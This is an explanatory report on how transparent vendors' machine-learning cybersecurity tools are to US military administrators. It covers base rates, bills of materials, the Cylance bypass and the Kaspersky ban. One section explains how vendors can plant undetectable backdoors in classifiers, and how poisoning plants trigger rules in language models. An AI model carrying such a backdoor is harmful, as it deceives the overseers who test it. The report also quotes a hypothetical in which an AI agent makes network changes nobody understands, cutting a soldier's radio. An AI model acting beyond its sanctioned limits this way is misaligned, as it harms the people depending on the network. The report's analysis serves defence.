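# Transparency of Vendor Algorithms in Military Cybersecurity: What Administrators Need to Know Before Trusting Machine-Learning Tools

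## The 2019 request to industry and the tools it concerns

The US Department of Defense defends its computer networks partly with machine-learning tools, software whose rules a company has derived from large collections of examples instead of writing them by hand. The company that builds, trains and updates a tool (the vendor) seldom lets customers examine its inner workings. The person who runs the network and its tools (the administrator) must still decide how far to rely on it. Transparency here means any information that would give the administrator good grounds for that decision, from how the vendor trained the tool to visible signs that it has started to fail.

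Vice Admiral Nancy Norton addressed industry on 5 February 2019 at a symposium of AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics. According to AFCEA's *DISA Calls on Industry to Build Transparency into Artificial Intelligence* (2019), she wanted companies to show "what goes into the algorithms" and to let administrators recognise when something is going wrong and "back it out and restart as necessary". She said the purpose was to make users and administrators confident that a tool would do nothing they did not want.

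Norton directed the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), whose roughly 16,000 people build and run the military's shared networks, and commanded the headquarters that directs the defence of the whole Department of Defense Information Network. She had explained the second job to senators a week before the speech, in the hearing printed as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense Enterprise-Wide Cybersecurity Policies and Architecture* (2020). Forty-three services, commands and agencies owned parts of the network, and about 250,000 people worked on it. Most of them did not report to her, but she could give binding directions to all of them, including every system administrator. Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton now holds both posts, and the headquarters is called the DoD Cyber Defense Command (DVIDS, 2026). In his Senate testimony, *Statement by Lieutenant General Paul T. Stanton*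 (2025), he described the network as an amalgamation of industry products and added that industry designs its products for commercial markets.

Norton favoured automation because the network received 1.5 billion cyber events a day, which she said nobody could process by hand. She also criticised keeping a human in the loop at all times (a person who follows each step and can intervene at any point), because people introduce errors and slow the defence down. She was surely right about speed: according to written testimony at the Senate hearing, one automated system made 19 million blocks a day and another made 7 million. She offered no figures for her claim about errors, and its truth depends on how often the tool errs, which an administrator cannot see. She said industry concentrates on what will "deliver fast and earn profits", and that the department would have to force transparency on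 it, even if that meant slower products and a narrower market.

Her figure of 1.5 billion events a day is best taken as a rough idea of how much a tool would have to sort through. The glossary entry *event*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an event as any observable occurrence in a network or system, so an ordinary login counts as much as a break-in. The public counts also disagree. According to the January 2019 testimony, DISA was preventing about one billion events a *month*. A year later, *DISA Defending, Improving DOD Network, Director Says* (Vergun, 2020) again reported 1.5 billion a day, this time as attempted attacks that DISA blocked. Later in 2020, *COVID-Related Telework Accelerates DISA's Zero-Trust Adoption* (Lopez, 2020) quoted Norton at more than a billion a month. Since 1.5 billion a day is 45 billion a month, these statements probably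 count different things. DISA has also published a daily breakdown of 800 million events logged, 300 million malicious actions blocked and 10 million alerts and alarms.

### Four kinds of tool

A malware classifier sorts files into malicious and harmless. CrowdStrike, a US security company, sells one, and its chief scientist, Sven Krasser, described it at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019). The classifier uses measurements of each file, including its size, its entropy (how random its bytes look, which tends to rise when someone has compressed or encrypted the contents), whether it has a digital signature, the function names in it and its icon. CrowdStrike trains its models centrally, with the help of some 250 billion events a day from sensors on customers' computers, and can run them either in its own cloud or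 on the computer that needs protecting. Krasser showed a chart of one model that had detected from the high nineties to nearly 100 percent of new malware for several months, with no visible decay. The chart is the vendor's own, and a detection rate doesn't show how many harmless files the model flagged. Such a vendor normally doesn't disclose the labelled files, the full list of features or the score above which a file counts as malicious.

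Anomaly detectors flag unusual behaviour, so they are the natural choice against an intruder who has stolen a real user's password and uses no malware. At the same workshop, Alex Kantchelian of Google described a detector his team built to catch improper access to the company's internal documents. The input describes the employee (job title, department, past behaviour, access rights) and the document, which is represented by the set of people who have opened it before. The output indicates whether it is expected or odd for this employee to open this document. Google had few real attacks to learn from, so the team treated every access in the historical record as normal and created anomalous examples by randomly pairing employees with documents they had never opened, such as a receptionist with the hardware designs for an unreleased product.

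The detector found staff collecting documents for a competing business and the early activity of a red team (colleagues who play the attacker as an exercise). It also raised false alarms over people changing jobs. Kantchelian called the false-alarm rate very low but gave no figure.

Google built this tool for itself, so it did not depend on a vendor for information about it. A military buyer would need to know whose behaviour the vendor had used to define normal activity, and over what period. If an intruder was already active during that period, the training data would have included the intruder's activity as normal. A more common danger is that the buyer's network differs from the one used for training. Experts in Breaking Defense's *‘I’m disappointed’: Pentagon CIO cybersecurity chief asks industry, where’s my AI?* warned that a detector trained on another network's normal activity could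 shut down legitimate operations.

The third kind of tool takes action itself, and Nextgov's *DISA Is Looking to Buy AI-Powered Cyber Defenses* describes DISA's 2019 request for one. The software was to take in terabytes of data a day from more than 1,500 organisations, identify the kind of attack under way, pick the matching playbook (a fixed list of steps for responding to a given type of incident) and carry it out with no human involved. DISA wanted it to handle nearly 300 entries in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that the non-profit MITRE maintains. An administrator can read a playbook line by line, but a vendor would probably keep private the model that recognises the attack and so determines which playbook runs. DISA's solicitation also described the system as "virtually" eliminating its false positives and negatives over time, but this was a hope that no measurement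 supported.

Language-model agents are the newest kind of tool. An agent receives an instruction in ordinary language along with data from the network, then chooses and carries out a series of actions through other software without following a fixed list. Army Cyber Command began developing AI agents in April 2026 under a group called Task Force Lexington, and by October it had mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team of them, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). Humans still checked all their work. Through a separate effort, Project Griffin, the Army plans to buy agents that respond to threats on their own. An agent usually relies on a language model that another company trained. Both companies may keep details secret, and the firm that sells the agent may know little more about the model's training data than the administrator does.

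Stanton told a conference that an agent might change a configuration that nobody on his side understands, and that the change might cut an infantryman's radio in the middle of a fight (Lawrence, 2026, *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’*). He would not accept that risk. Yet by November he was also arguing that the department must run its defences "agentically" or fall behind, and that this required visibility to match the control (Harper, 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*).

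### Recall, precision and the rarity of attacks

Recall and precision describe how well a detector works. Recall is the share of real attacks or malicious files that the tool detects. Precision is the share of the tool's alerts that are correct. Precision depends partly on the false-alarm rate, which is the share of *harmless* events that set off an alert. When attacks are rare, a low false-alarm rate does not imply high precision, though people often assume it does.

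As an illustration, suppose a tool examines 1.5 billion events in a day, of which 1,500 are malicious, and has 99% recall and a 0.1% false-alarm rate.

- True alerts: 99% of 1,500, or 1,485. The tool misses 15 attacks.
- False alerts: 0.1% of the remaining 1,499,998,500 events, or about 1.5 million.
- Precision: 1,485 out of roughly 1,501,500 alerts, or about 0.1%.

So about one alert in a thousand is correct. If analysts needed five minutes to read and investigate each alert, the day's alerts would take 125,000 hours. That is about 15,600 eight-hour shifts, or nearly one for each of the roughly 16,000 people in DISA's workforce.

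In general, with recall *r*, false-alarm rate *f* and a share *p* of events that are malicious,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}.$$

When *p* is tiny and false alerts far outnumber true ones, precision is roughly *rp/f*, and better recall hardly helps. Perfect recall in the example would add 15 true alerts, compared with 1.5 million false ones. For half of the alerts to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million, a thousandth of the rate assumed here.

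The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000, calling it the base-rate fallacy, and it still applies. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning methods for detecting intrusions still had false-alarm rates of around one in a hundred, with rare exceptions reaching one in a thousand. The 0.1% rate in the example is therefore better than most of these methods achieve.

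The assumption that one event in a million is malicious is harder to defend, but it has some support. Pomerleau (2018) reported Norton's statement that DISA handled roughly a billion events in a month and intervened in nearly 1,000 incidents. That is also about one in a million, although one incident may involve many events and DISA's automatic defences had already blocked most of the attempts. Networks also filter traffic in layers, so no single tool would face the raw total. Even so, Deepak Seth, an engineer who led a later DISA trial of machine learning, said in AFCEA's *DISA Applies AI to Network Defense* that DISA analysts' work on sensor data was "often riddled with false positives".

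A vendor can truthfully quote a very different precision for the same tool. If half the test files are malicious, 99% recall and a 0.1% false-alarm rate give a precision of 99.9%. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends precision and recall for rare events but warns that both can mislead when the test set contains too many attacks. An administrator who is given a precision figure should ask how common attacks were in the test.

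Krasser pointed out that even if a detector has 99% recall, an attacker who makes 500 independent attempts has a 99.3% chance of getting through at least once. The consequences of an error depend on what the tool does next. If a classifier only reports, a false alert takes up an analyst's time, while playbook software with the same error rates would take 1.5 million actions a day against harmless activity.

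### Trust, trustworthiness and assurance

Trust is an administrator's willingness to rely on a tool, while a tool is trustworthy if it does what its users need under the conditions in which they use it. Either can exist without the other. Norton spoke of a "fear of doing something different" that makes people cling to manual control, and a polished demonstration might remove that fear without improving the tool. Kantchelian described the opposite case, in which analysts who face many false alarms lose confidence in a detector and may then ignore it when it is right.

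Assurance connects the two. It is the evidence and argument that justify relying on a tool *for a stated use*. Krasser's chart provides some assurance that a classifier finds new malicious files, but no assurance that the classifier should be allowed to delete files unattended on a warship, where a false alarm could disable something the crew needs.

Brian Hermann, who runs DISA's purchasing programmes for cyber defence, would like to automate 75 to 80% of what a network defender does in a day. He wants AI tools that make some defensive decisions on the fly. But he said in MeriTalk's *DISA Cyber Chief Sees AI Taking Over Up to 80%* that the department does not yet know how to be confident in those decisions, or how to be sure that an adversary has not hijacked them.

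### Three demands, separately

Norton made several different demands in a single sentence. Disclosing what goes into an algorithm is the vendor's job, and much of it can happen before anyone buys the tool. The administrator has to recognise failures while the tool is running, by comparing its output with what later proves to be true. Backing out and restarting requires engineering work done in advance.

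Full disclosure would not let an administrator recognise a failure. Krasser, who works for the company that holds all the files, told the workshop that these models are so abstract and high-dimensional that there is sometimes no way to understand why they detect one thing and miss another. Documents from the time of sale also cannot show later changes to the network.

Some officials have asked for less than Norton did. At the 2024 event that Breaking Defense covered, David McKeown, the Pentagon's senior information security officer, said that vendors would never share their code. He added that he did not necessarily need to see it, as long as he knew that they developed it in a secure environment. That would address concerns about sabotage during development, but the administrator still would not know how often the tool is wrong.

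Administrators can recognize some faults without disclosure from the vendor. Any analyst notices a flood of false alerts. Missed attacks are much harder to notice because they produce no output, and CrowdStrike has people examine what its tools detect in the field partly to avoid this kind of silent failure. Even a fault that is noticed quickly can be hard to repair. In Stanton's example, an administrator might see within seconds that an agent had changed a setting and still have no quick way to reconnect the infantryman. Returning the agent to last month's version (rollback) would not reconnect him, because the changed setting is on the network, where somebody has to reverse it (undo).

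Even flawless rollback and undo features also won't help an administrator who never learns there is a reason to use them. Restarting the tool then raises the other two demands again. Somebody has to know what went wrong, which may require information only the vendor has, and check that the fault is gone. Otherwise, the tool may repeat it.

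## What a vendor can disclose, and what disclosure proves

Norton asked companies to show what goes into their algorithms but didn't specify how much they should show. A vendor could meet the wording of her request with a two-page description or with the trained model itself. The table lists four levels of disclosure, from least to most demanding for the vendor. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its output.

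| Level | Question it answers | What it leaves open | Main cost to the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation of purpose, training data and known failures | What did the vendor mean the tool to do, and where does it know the tool fails? | Whether the account is true, and any failures the vendor has not found | Admitting weaknesses to buyers |
| Bill of materials | Which models, datasets and software are in the tool, and who made them? | How well the parts work together | Naming suppliers and keeping the list current |
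| Free querying | What does the tool do with this particular input? | Every input that nobody has tried | Customers can map the tool's blind spots or train a copy on its answers |
| Source code, weights and training records | How did the vendor make the tool, and does the product match the description? | What a large model will do with new inputs, and what the next update will contain | Exposing trade secrets, and paying for secure inspection |

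A buyer can have one level without those above it in the table. For example, anyone who has installed a malware classifier can feed it files, even if the vendor has documented nothing. Free querying means the customer is also allowed to probe the tool systematically, with no cap on attempts, and ideally sees its score as well as its verdict.

### Documentation and bills of materials

Good documentation would answer some of the earlier questions about the four kinds of tool, such as whose behaviour an anomaly detector learned to treat as normal. The administrator has only the vendor's word for the answers, but written answers are still useful because the administrator can later compare them with what the tool does. A vendor that can't say where its training files came from has probably not checked them for tampering.

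A software bill of materials lists a program's components, so anyone who has the list can check whether a newly discovered flaw in a component affects them. Germany's federal cybersecurity office (BSI) published the plan for an AI version in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary guidance on the minimum contents in May. The guidance has seven groups of entries, which cover the list itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance indicators.

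Several of these entries would help a military administrator. The lineage entry lists any earlier model that the vendor trained further or used as a teacher. The dataset entries cover where the data came from, how it was collected and labelled, and whether it includes material related to national security. The vendor also describes which outside services the system contacts and whether it uses customers' data to improve the model. Using customers' data this way might rule a tool out for a classified network, regardless of its accuracy.

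The guidance also asks for a hash of each model, which is a short string computed from the model file. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the hash, so an administrator can recompute it to confirm that the installed model is the one on the list and to notice when an update has replaced it. A dataset hash ties the vendor to a particular set of training data without revealing the data. If a dispute arises, an examiner can check the vendor's stored copy against the hash.

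Only someone who has the model file can check its hash. The G7 group lets whoever writes a list enter "unknown" when they have no access to the file. This would apply to an agent that calls a language model on another company's servers. Neither the agent's vendor nor the administrator could then use the list to confirm that the model hasn't changed since last week.

The guidance barely covers how well a tool detects attacks. Its example performance indicators include uptime, response time and the volume of requests a system can handle, and its example security metric is resistance to manipulation, but it omits recall, precision and the false-alarm rate. The group also considered an entry for how much a system decides by itself, but left it out, partly because countries may regulate it differently. An administrator choosing playbook software or an agent would probably want that entry more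 than most of the others. The group concedes that a bill of materials is not enough by itself and that users must connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. It reports no trial of whether administrators who have such a list find problems sooner.

Work on adoption is at an early stage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) reports that groups within OWASP, a software security community, are exploring open-source tools for producing the lists. Because an AI system is also ordinary software, the G7 entries supplement the standard ones. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners revised those standard entries in July 2026 in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. Some military suppliers may have little choice about providing standard software lists. Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill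 of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025) advises companies interested in Golden Dome, the US missile-defence programme, to prepare lists that go down to individual components.

### Querying, and the flaw in Cylance's antivirus

Customers who can query a tool freely do not have to rely on the vendor's description of it. But they learn only about the inputs they think to try, and a 2019 case shows how much they can miss.

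Cylance, owned by BlackBerry, sold PROTECT, a malware classifier built on a neural network. On 18 July 2019, researchers at Skylight Cyber announced that simple changes to most known malicious files would make the product accept them. They had reverse engineered it, working out its design from the copy that customers receive. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers found what they called a bias towards a video game, so files resembling the game seemed to get special treatment.

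The CERT Coordination Center, a US clearing house for reports of software flaws, attributed the problem to the product's design. According to its note *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), Cylance had combined its models in an unusual way so that the product would also pass trusted programs, and the result relied too heavily on specific details of a file. The bypass reportedly worked on about 85% of the malicious files tested, but on 50% in Cylance's own tests. The center published neither set of test files, so readers can't tell from the note which figure is more accurate, but it judged that an attacker would need little effort either way. Krasser's point about repeated attempts also applies here, since even at 50%, four altered files would give an attacker a 94% chance of getting at least one through.

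BlackBerry (2019) denied that the bypass was universal, saying that it worked against one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. The company added controls to detect tampering with a file's features, strengthened the model against features that carried disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Cylance told the center that these changes had fully fixed the problem. The center expected the patch to stop the specific technique, but thought that the remaining features "almost certainly" left an attacker enough room to evade detection, and it advised customers to add other layers of detection.

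The more limited kinds of disclosure probably would not have exposed this flaw. Cylance says it learned of the flaw on the day of the announcement, so its documentation could not have listed it. A bill of materials would have recorded that the product contained a neural network, but probably not this weakness. A customer who tested the product on ordinary malware could have seen good results, because it failed only on files altered in a particular way. The researchers knew which alterations to try because they had studied the product's internals. Cylance had access to those internals all along, so access alone was evidently not enough without someone looking for this kind of weakness.

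Products that connected to Cylance's services from 21 July onwards should have applied the patch silently. This was convenient for most customers, but any earlier evaluation of the product then described a different model from the one they were running. A computer on an isolated military network would have kept the flawed model until somebody brought it the update.

### Inspecting the code, and the ban on Kaspersky

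Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, offers customers one of the most extensive forms of inspection available. Under pressure, it announced independent reviews of its code and three "transparency centers" (Fortune, 2017) after the US government, in CISA's *BOD 17-01*, had ordered federal agencies to remove its products. Kaspersky complained that the government had produced no technical evidence against it.

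Kaspersky now lists centres in 13 cities, from Bogotá to Zurich. It invites national cybersecurity agencies and business customers to read the source code of all the products that run on customers' own premises, along with its threat detection rules and every version of its antivirus database updates. Visitors can also rebuild the software from the source code and check that the result matches the released product. Without this check, a dishonest vendor could show inspectors clean code and ship something else. Kaspersky refuses entry to intelligence and law enforcement agencies that can carry out offensive cyber operations. This rule protects its other customers, but it probably excludes some of the people best able to find a well-hidden flaw.

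In 2024 the US Commerce Department nevertheless banned the company from selling antivirus and cybersecurity products to anyone in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) considers whether somebody could use the software to harm the country, rather than how well it detects malware. Most of the department's reasons concern matters that reading the code could not settle.

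The department began with Russian law, which it found requires Kaspersky to comply with requests from the Russian security service. The company did not dispute this. An inspector can establish what the code does now, but not what a government may later order its developers to do, which depends on the law and on who employs them.

Updates raised a similar problem. Antivirus software runs in the core of the operating system, with full access to the computer, and constantly needs new detection rules. Approving every previous update would not show inspectors whether the next one was safe. The department also worried that Kaspersky could leave chosen customers exposed to a known attack by withholding an update, and an inspector would have no malicious code to find.

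The department's remaining concern was the information Kaspersky holds. The company learns what software runs on each computer it protects around the world, and its researchers often learn of new vulnerabilities before the public does. The department pointed out that Kaspersky could help an attacker by passing this information on, without adding any code to its product. Kaspersky replied that its staff in Russia saw only aggregated data or data they could not attribute to individuals. The department rejected this because the company's leaders could change its internal data policies at will.

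The public text doesn't assess the transparency centres, and the detailed response to Kaspersky's proposed safeguards is in a confidential appendix. The public argument is based largely on what the company could do or be forced to do. That is a reasonable basis for excluding a supplier from sensitive networks, but it gives an outsider no way to judge how likely the harm was. An American vendor would not be under the Russian government's authority, but it would have the same deep access to the computer and the same control over updates, so the limits of code inspection would still apply.

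### Backdoors that an examiner cannot find

A dishonest vendor might also hide a backdoor in the model itself, which would let anyone with a secret key change the tool's output at will. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a vendor can plant some backdoors that no feasible examination would reveal.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on held-out applications and finds it as accurate as the company promised. But the company can tell an applicant how to alter the last few digits of the requested amount so that the bank approves the loan. Similarly, someone who knew of a backdoor in a malware classifier could slightly change a malicious file so that the tool classifies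 it as harmless.

One of their constructions defeats an examiner who can only query the tool. It uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, although anyone with the matching public key can check it. The dishonest vendor starts with an honest classifier *h* and treats part of each input as a message *m* and the rest as a possible signature *σ*. The backdoored classifier is then

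$$\tilde h(m,\sigma)=\begin{cases}\text{the output the key holder wants} & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } m,\\ h(m,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the one without the backdoor. If one input in 2¹²⁸ contained a valid signature, a tool that examined 1.5 billion random inputs a day would need more than 10²⁶ years, on average, to find one. The two classifiers would therefore have the same recall and precision in any test the buyer could run.

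This proof applies to every kind of classifier, because the vendor adds the signature check alongside the original model. It assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. An examiner with full access might notice the signature check in the code, since Goldwasser and colleagues did not disguise it, but still could not produce an input that triggers it.

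Another construction survives full access, but the proof covers only two simple kinds of model. One of them, random Fourier features, computes

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big).$$

Here *x* is the input, and an honest vendor draws the numbers *g* and *b* at random and trains only the weights *w*. A dishonest vendor draws *g* and *b* from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern. Adding the key to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which flips the sign of each term and reverses the verdict. To distinguish the rigged numbers from honest ones, an examiner would have to solve a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The other model is a neural network with one hidden layer of random features, and its proof instead assumes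 that it is hard to find a sparse pattern hidden in random data.

An examiner who has the weights, the architecture and all the training data may still fail to detect tampering. If the vendor tampered only with the random numbers used in training, a proof that it ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data wouldn't help. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply those numbers or that the vendor could prove it drew them fairly. This might work when a customer rents computing power and dictates the training procedure. But a military buyer usually pays the vendor to devise the procedure, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave that harder case open.

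They also considered ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. A buyer could train the delivered model a little further, but the signature backdoor can survive this. Averaging the tool's answers over slightly altered copies of each input neutralises a backdoor if the attacker's change to the input is small compared with the alterations. However, a vendor who knows the size of the alterations can design a backdoor that survives them, and larger alterations make the tool less accurate.

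The result for query access is general, so no amount of querying can rule out a backdoor planted by a vendor with the skill and the motive. The full-access result is narrower, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept. The proof does not extend to networks in which all the layers are trained, as is normal for modern neural networks, let alone to large language models. It also does not show how often vendors plant backdoors.

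The preprint *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes a limit on the danger from an outsider who tampers with an honest vendor's training data. It considers attackers who plant a trigger rule only through the labels on poisoned examples. The attack works only if the model learns the rule from those examples, so a defender with full access and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn this way, the attack also fails.

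Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the attacker's secret was a single position in the input, the success of the attack and the defender's ability to recover the rule rose together. When the secret was chosen to make the rule cryptographically hard, both stayed at chance. However, the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and may have none until a red team finds some or a real attack takes place. Recovering the rule from such examples is also different from discovering that a backdoor exists. The theorem also does not restrict a dishonest vendor, who can tamper with the random numbers or write the weights directly. Access to the weights therefore protects better against someone who has sabotaged the vendor than against the vendor itself.

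### The case for secrecy

Vendors argue that disclosure would help attackers. The argument needs several premises, and they are not equally strong.

Its first premise, that knowing how a tool decides makes the tool easier to evade, is true. The Skylight researchers needed that knowledge. Cryptographers usually answer such concerns with Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The principle fits a malware classifier badly because a classifier has no key that the vendor can replace after a leak, and changing what the model has learned means retraining it.

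The argument also depends on attackers being unable to get the knowledge unless the vendor releases it, but in the Cylance case researchers recovered the important features from the product without any disclosure. The CERT Coordination Center expected their method to work on other companies' machine-learning products too. Secrecy still slows an attacker down, probably more so when the model runs only on the vendor's servers and the attacker has no copy to take apart. But a capable foreign intelligence service can buy or steal commercial software, so the armed forces should assume that their most serious opponents will study any widely sold detector.

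The risk that attackers will learn what a vendor tells a customer depends on how the vendor discloses it. Anyone can read a public web page, but the risk is much lower in a room where visitors may read code but not remove it, as at Kaspersky's centres. The vendor could also open its records to an independent examiner who reports only the conclusions. Leaks remain possible, and every additional reader adds to the risk.

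Finally, withholding information is justified only if the harm from a leak would outweigh what the customer gains from disclosure. That balance varies by item. An attacker would learn little from the dates of the training data, but they could matter a great deal to an administrator. The exact weights would be valuable to an attacker but of little direct use to most administrators, who lack the time and training to analyse them. Known failures are harder to judge, because both attackers and administrators can use a list of what a detector misses to find gaps in the defences. It is sensible for the vendor to give that list to the people who must compensate for the gaps, and for them to guard it like any other record of weaknesses in their defences.

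Vendors can also object that disclosure would expose trade secrets. A vendor may have spent years collecting and labelling files, and a competitor who obtained the labels, features or weights could copy the result cheaply. If customers demanded all three, some vendors would refuse to sell to the military and others would invest less. Norton was willing to accept a narrower market, but she didn't estimate how much narrower.

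This objection is a strong one against publication, but less so against confidential inspection. A vendor can describe where its data came from without handing over the data, and an examiner can check the description after agreeing not to copy anything. The G7 guidance already allows someone other than the producer to write a system's bill of materials. McKeown holds that the Pentagon need not see the code if it knows that the vendor developed it securely, and an outside examiner could establish that.

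An examiner can be hard to find because few people can analyse these models, and some of them work for the vendor's competitors. The examiner must be independent enough to report bad news even if the vendor is paying. The administrator receives the examiner's conclusion without the evidence, and that conclusion applies only to the version examined. Cylance changed its model within days, and antivirus companies may revise their detection rules daily, so the examiner's report should include a hash of the examined model and state which later changes would require a new examination.

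## Explaining a tool's decisions to the people who use it

An examiner can report on how a vendor built a tool, but an analyst still has to decide what to do about a particular alert, and an explanation of that alert may help. An administrator deciding whether to keep the tool needs an account of the rules it follows overall.

Some tools need no separate explanation because people can read the model itself. A decision tree, for example, is a series of yes-or-no questions about an input ("did this computer send more than 500 megabytes?") that ends in a verdict. If the tree is small, an analyst can follow the questions that led to one alert, and an administrator can read every branch. In their survey *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) argue for designing security models that people can read. They also found studies that had made readable models unreadable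 by replacing feature names with numbers. A vendor could hide its features in the same way.

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, consider it generally impractical in their field to replace models that nobody can read (black boxes) with readable ones, because network data are so complex. An unrestricted decision tree can have thousands of nodes, too many for anyone to take in. If a vendor uses a black box, such as a neural network, someone has to produce an explanation afterwards. A local explanation covers one output, and a global explanation summarises the whole model.

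### How an alert gets its weights

LIME and SHAP are two common methods of local explanation. They give each feature of an input a weight for its contribution to the tool's score. Both methods alter the input and record how the score changes, so a customer can use them without seeing inside the tool, as long as the vendor shows the score and lets the customer query the tool freely.

Suppose a detector flags a desktop computer that sent 900 megabytes at 2 a.m. to a server it had never contacted. The detector scores connections from 0 to 1. This one scores 0.90, and ordinary traffic averages 0.10. SHAP divides the 0.80 difference among the features, which here are the volume, the hour and the destination. It does so by estimating the average score when some features keep their values from the alert and the others take values from ordinary traffic.

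| Features kept from the alert | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Volume | 0.30 |
| Hour | 0.15 |
| Destination | 0.20 |
| Volume and hour | 0.40 |
| Volume and destination | 0.80 |
| Hour and destination | 0.30 |
| All three | 0.90 |

SHAP then adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes. Volume adds 0.20 if it comes first, 0.25 if it follows the hour alone, 0.60 if it follows the destination alone, and 0.60 if it comes last. It comes first in two of the six orders and last in two, so its weight is

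$$\frac{2(0.20)+0.25+0.60+2(0.60)}{6}\approx 0.41.$$

The same calculation gives 0.31 for the destination and 0.08 for the hour, and the three weights add up to 0.80. With dozens of features, there are too many combinations to try, so in practice SHAP estimates the weights from a sample.

LIME makes many altered copies of the alert, records the detector's score for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. It chooses weights *w* that minimise

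$$\sum_{z}\pi(z)\Big(f(z)-w_0-\sum_j w_j z_j\Big)^2,$$

where *f(z)* is the detector's score for copy *z*, *z<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if the copy keeps feature *j* and 0 if not, and *π(z)* is larger for copies that closely resemble the alert.

The weights don't show that the detector responds mainly to the combination of volume and destination. In the table, volume alone raises the score by 0.20 and destination alone by 0.10, but together they raise it by 0.70. An analyst who read the weights of 0.41 and 0.31 as two separate grounds for suspicion might expect the detector to flag any large upload, including one to a familiar server.

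The weights also do not show whether the alert is correct. If the computer's owner had started using a new backup service that afternoon, the detector would have produced the same score and SHAP would have produced the same weights. The analyst would have to learn about the backup from another source. The weights depend on which traffic somebody chose to represent ordinary activity, and they apply only to this alert.

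### Fitting a decision tree to a black box

A global explanation has to cover the whole model and still be short enough to read. Jacobs and colleagues built a program called Trustee that is meant to produce such an explanation for any black-box model by fitting a decision tree to the model's behaviour.

1. Trustee runs the model on the model's own training inputs and records the outputs. It doesn't matter whether they are correct, because the aim is to copy the model.
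2. It draws a random sample of these records, fits a tree to one part of the sample, and compares the tree with the model on the rest.
3. It adds the cases on which the two disagree back to the pool, labelled with the model's output, so that later trees meet them more often. After repeating steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, it keeps the tree that matches the model best.
4. It cuts this tree down to the *k* branches that classify the most inputs. The user chooses *k*.
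5. It repeats the whole procedure several times and returns the tree that agrees most often with the others. This makes it less likely that the result depends on an unlucky sample.

Jacobs and colleagues call the match between tree and model fidelity, and for a classifier they measure it with the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

F1 normally compares a tool's output with the correct labels. Trustee instead compares the tree's output with the model's, so a tree that perfectly copies a useless detector has a fidelity of 1.

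Cutting the tree down reduces its fidelity somewhat. Jacobs and colleagues regard the branches that cover few inputs as mostly quirks of the training data, which a reader can ignore. Ignoring them seems risky in security, where the rare case may be the attack that matters most. A user can raise *k* to see more branches, but the procedure is partly random, so a second run may start from a different tree.

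Trustee also produces a report for an expert to study. If two or three features are enough to classify most of the traffic, the model may have learned something superficial, or the problem may simply be easy. The expert can remove the leading feature, retrain the model and extract a new tree to see what takes its place. Jacobs and colleagues are clear that confirming a single such fault proves the model cannot be trusted, but that finding none does not prove it can.

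Trustee requires the training data and unrestricted querying of the vendor's tool, and retraining the tool requires the vendor's cooperation. An administrator without the training data could perhaps use recordings of local traffic instead. Trustee's decision tree would then describe how the tool behaves on that traffic, which may be what the administrator most wants to know.

### Shortcuts in network data

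Trustee can reveal superficial patterns called shortcuts. A shortcut separates attacks from normal traffic in the training data but has no real connection to attacks, so it fails on other networks.

For *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023), Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues trained four kinds of model to recognise repeated password guessing against a web service, using 84 measurements of each connection. All the training traffic came from a university campus in Santa Barbara. Every model had a perfect F1 score on the campus data. On traffic between computers at three cloud providers, the scores fell to between 0.56 and 0.66, mainly because of false alarms.

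Trustee produced trees with the same top branches for all four models, and those branches relied almost entirely on time to live, a counter in each packet that every router reduces by one. Its value therefore depends on the packet's route. Nearly all the machines that generated normal traffic on campus had the same value because of the university's network layout, so the models learned to treat any other value as an attack. A detector with this fault would probably raise alarms about a deployed unit whose traffic reached headquarters through a few extra routers.

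The team collected new training data from a more varied set of machines, but the models then relied on a second shortcut, the amount of data the server reported it could accept at the start of a connection. This amount should be only weakly related to password guessing. For the third dataset, the team slowed the attack by opening a new connection for each guess, and added more normal traffic with greater variety.

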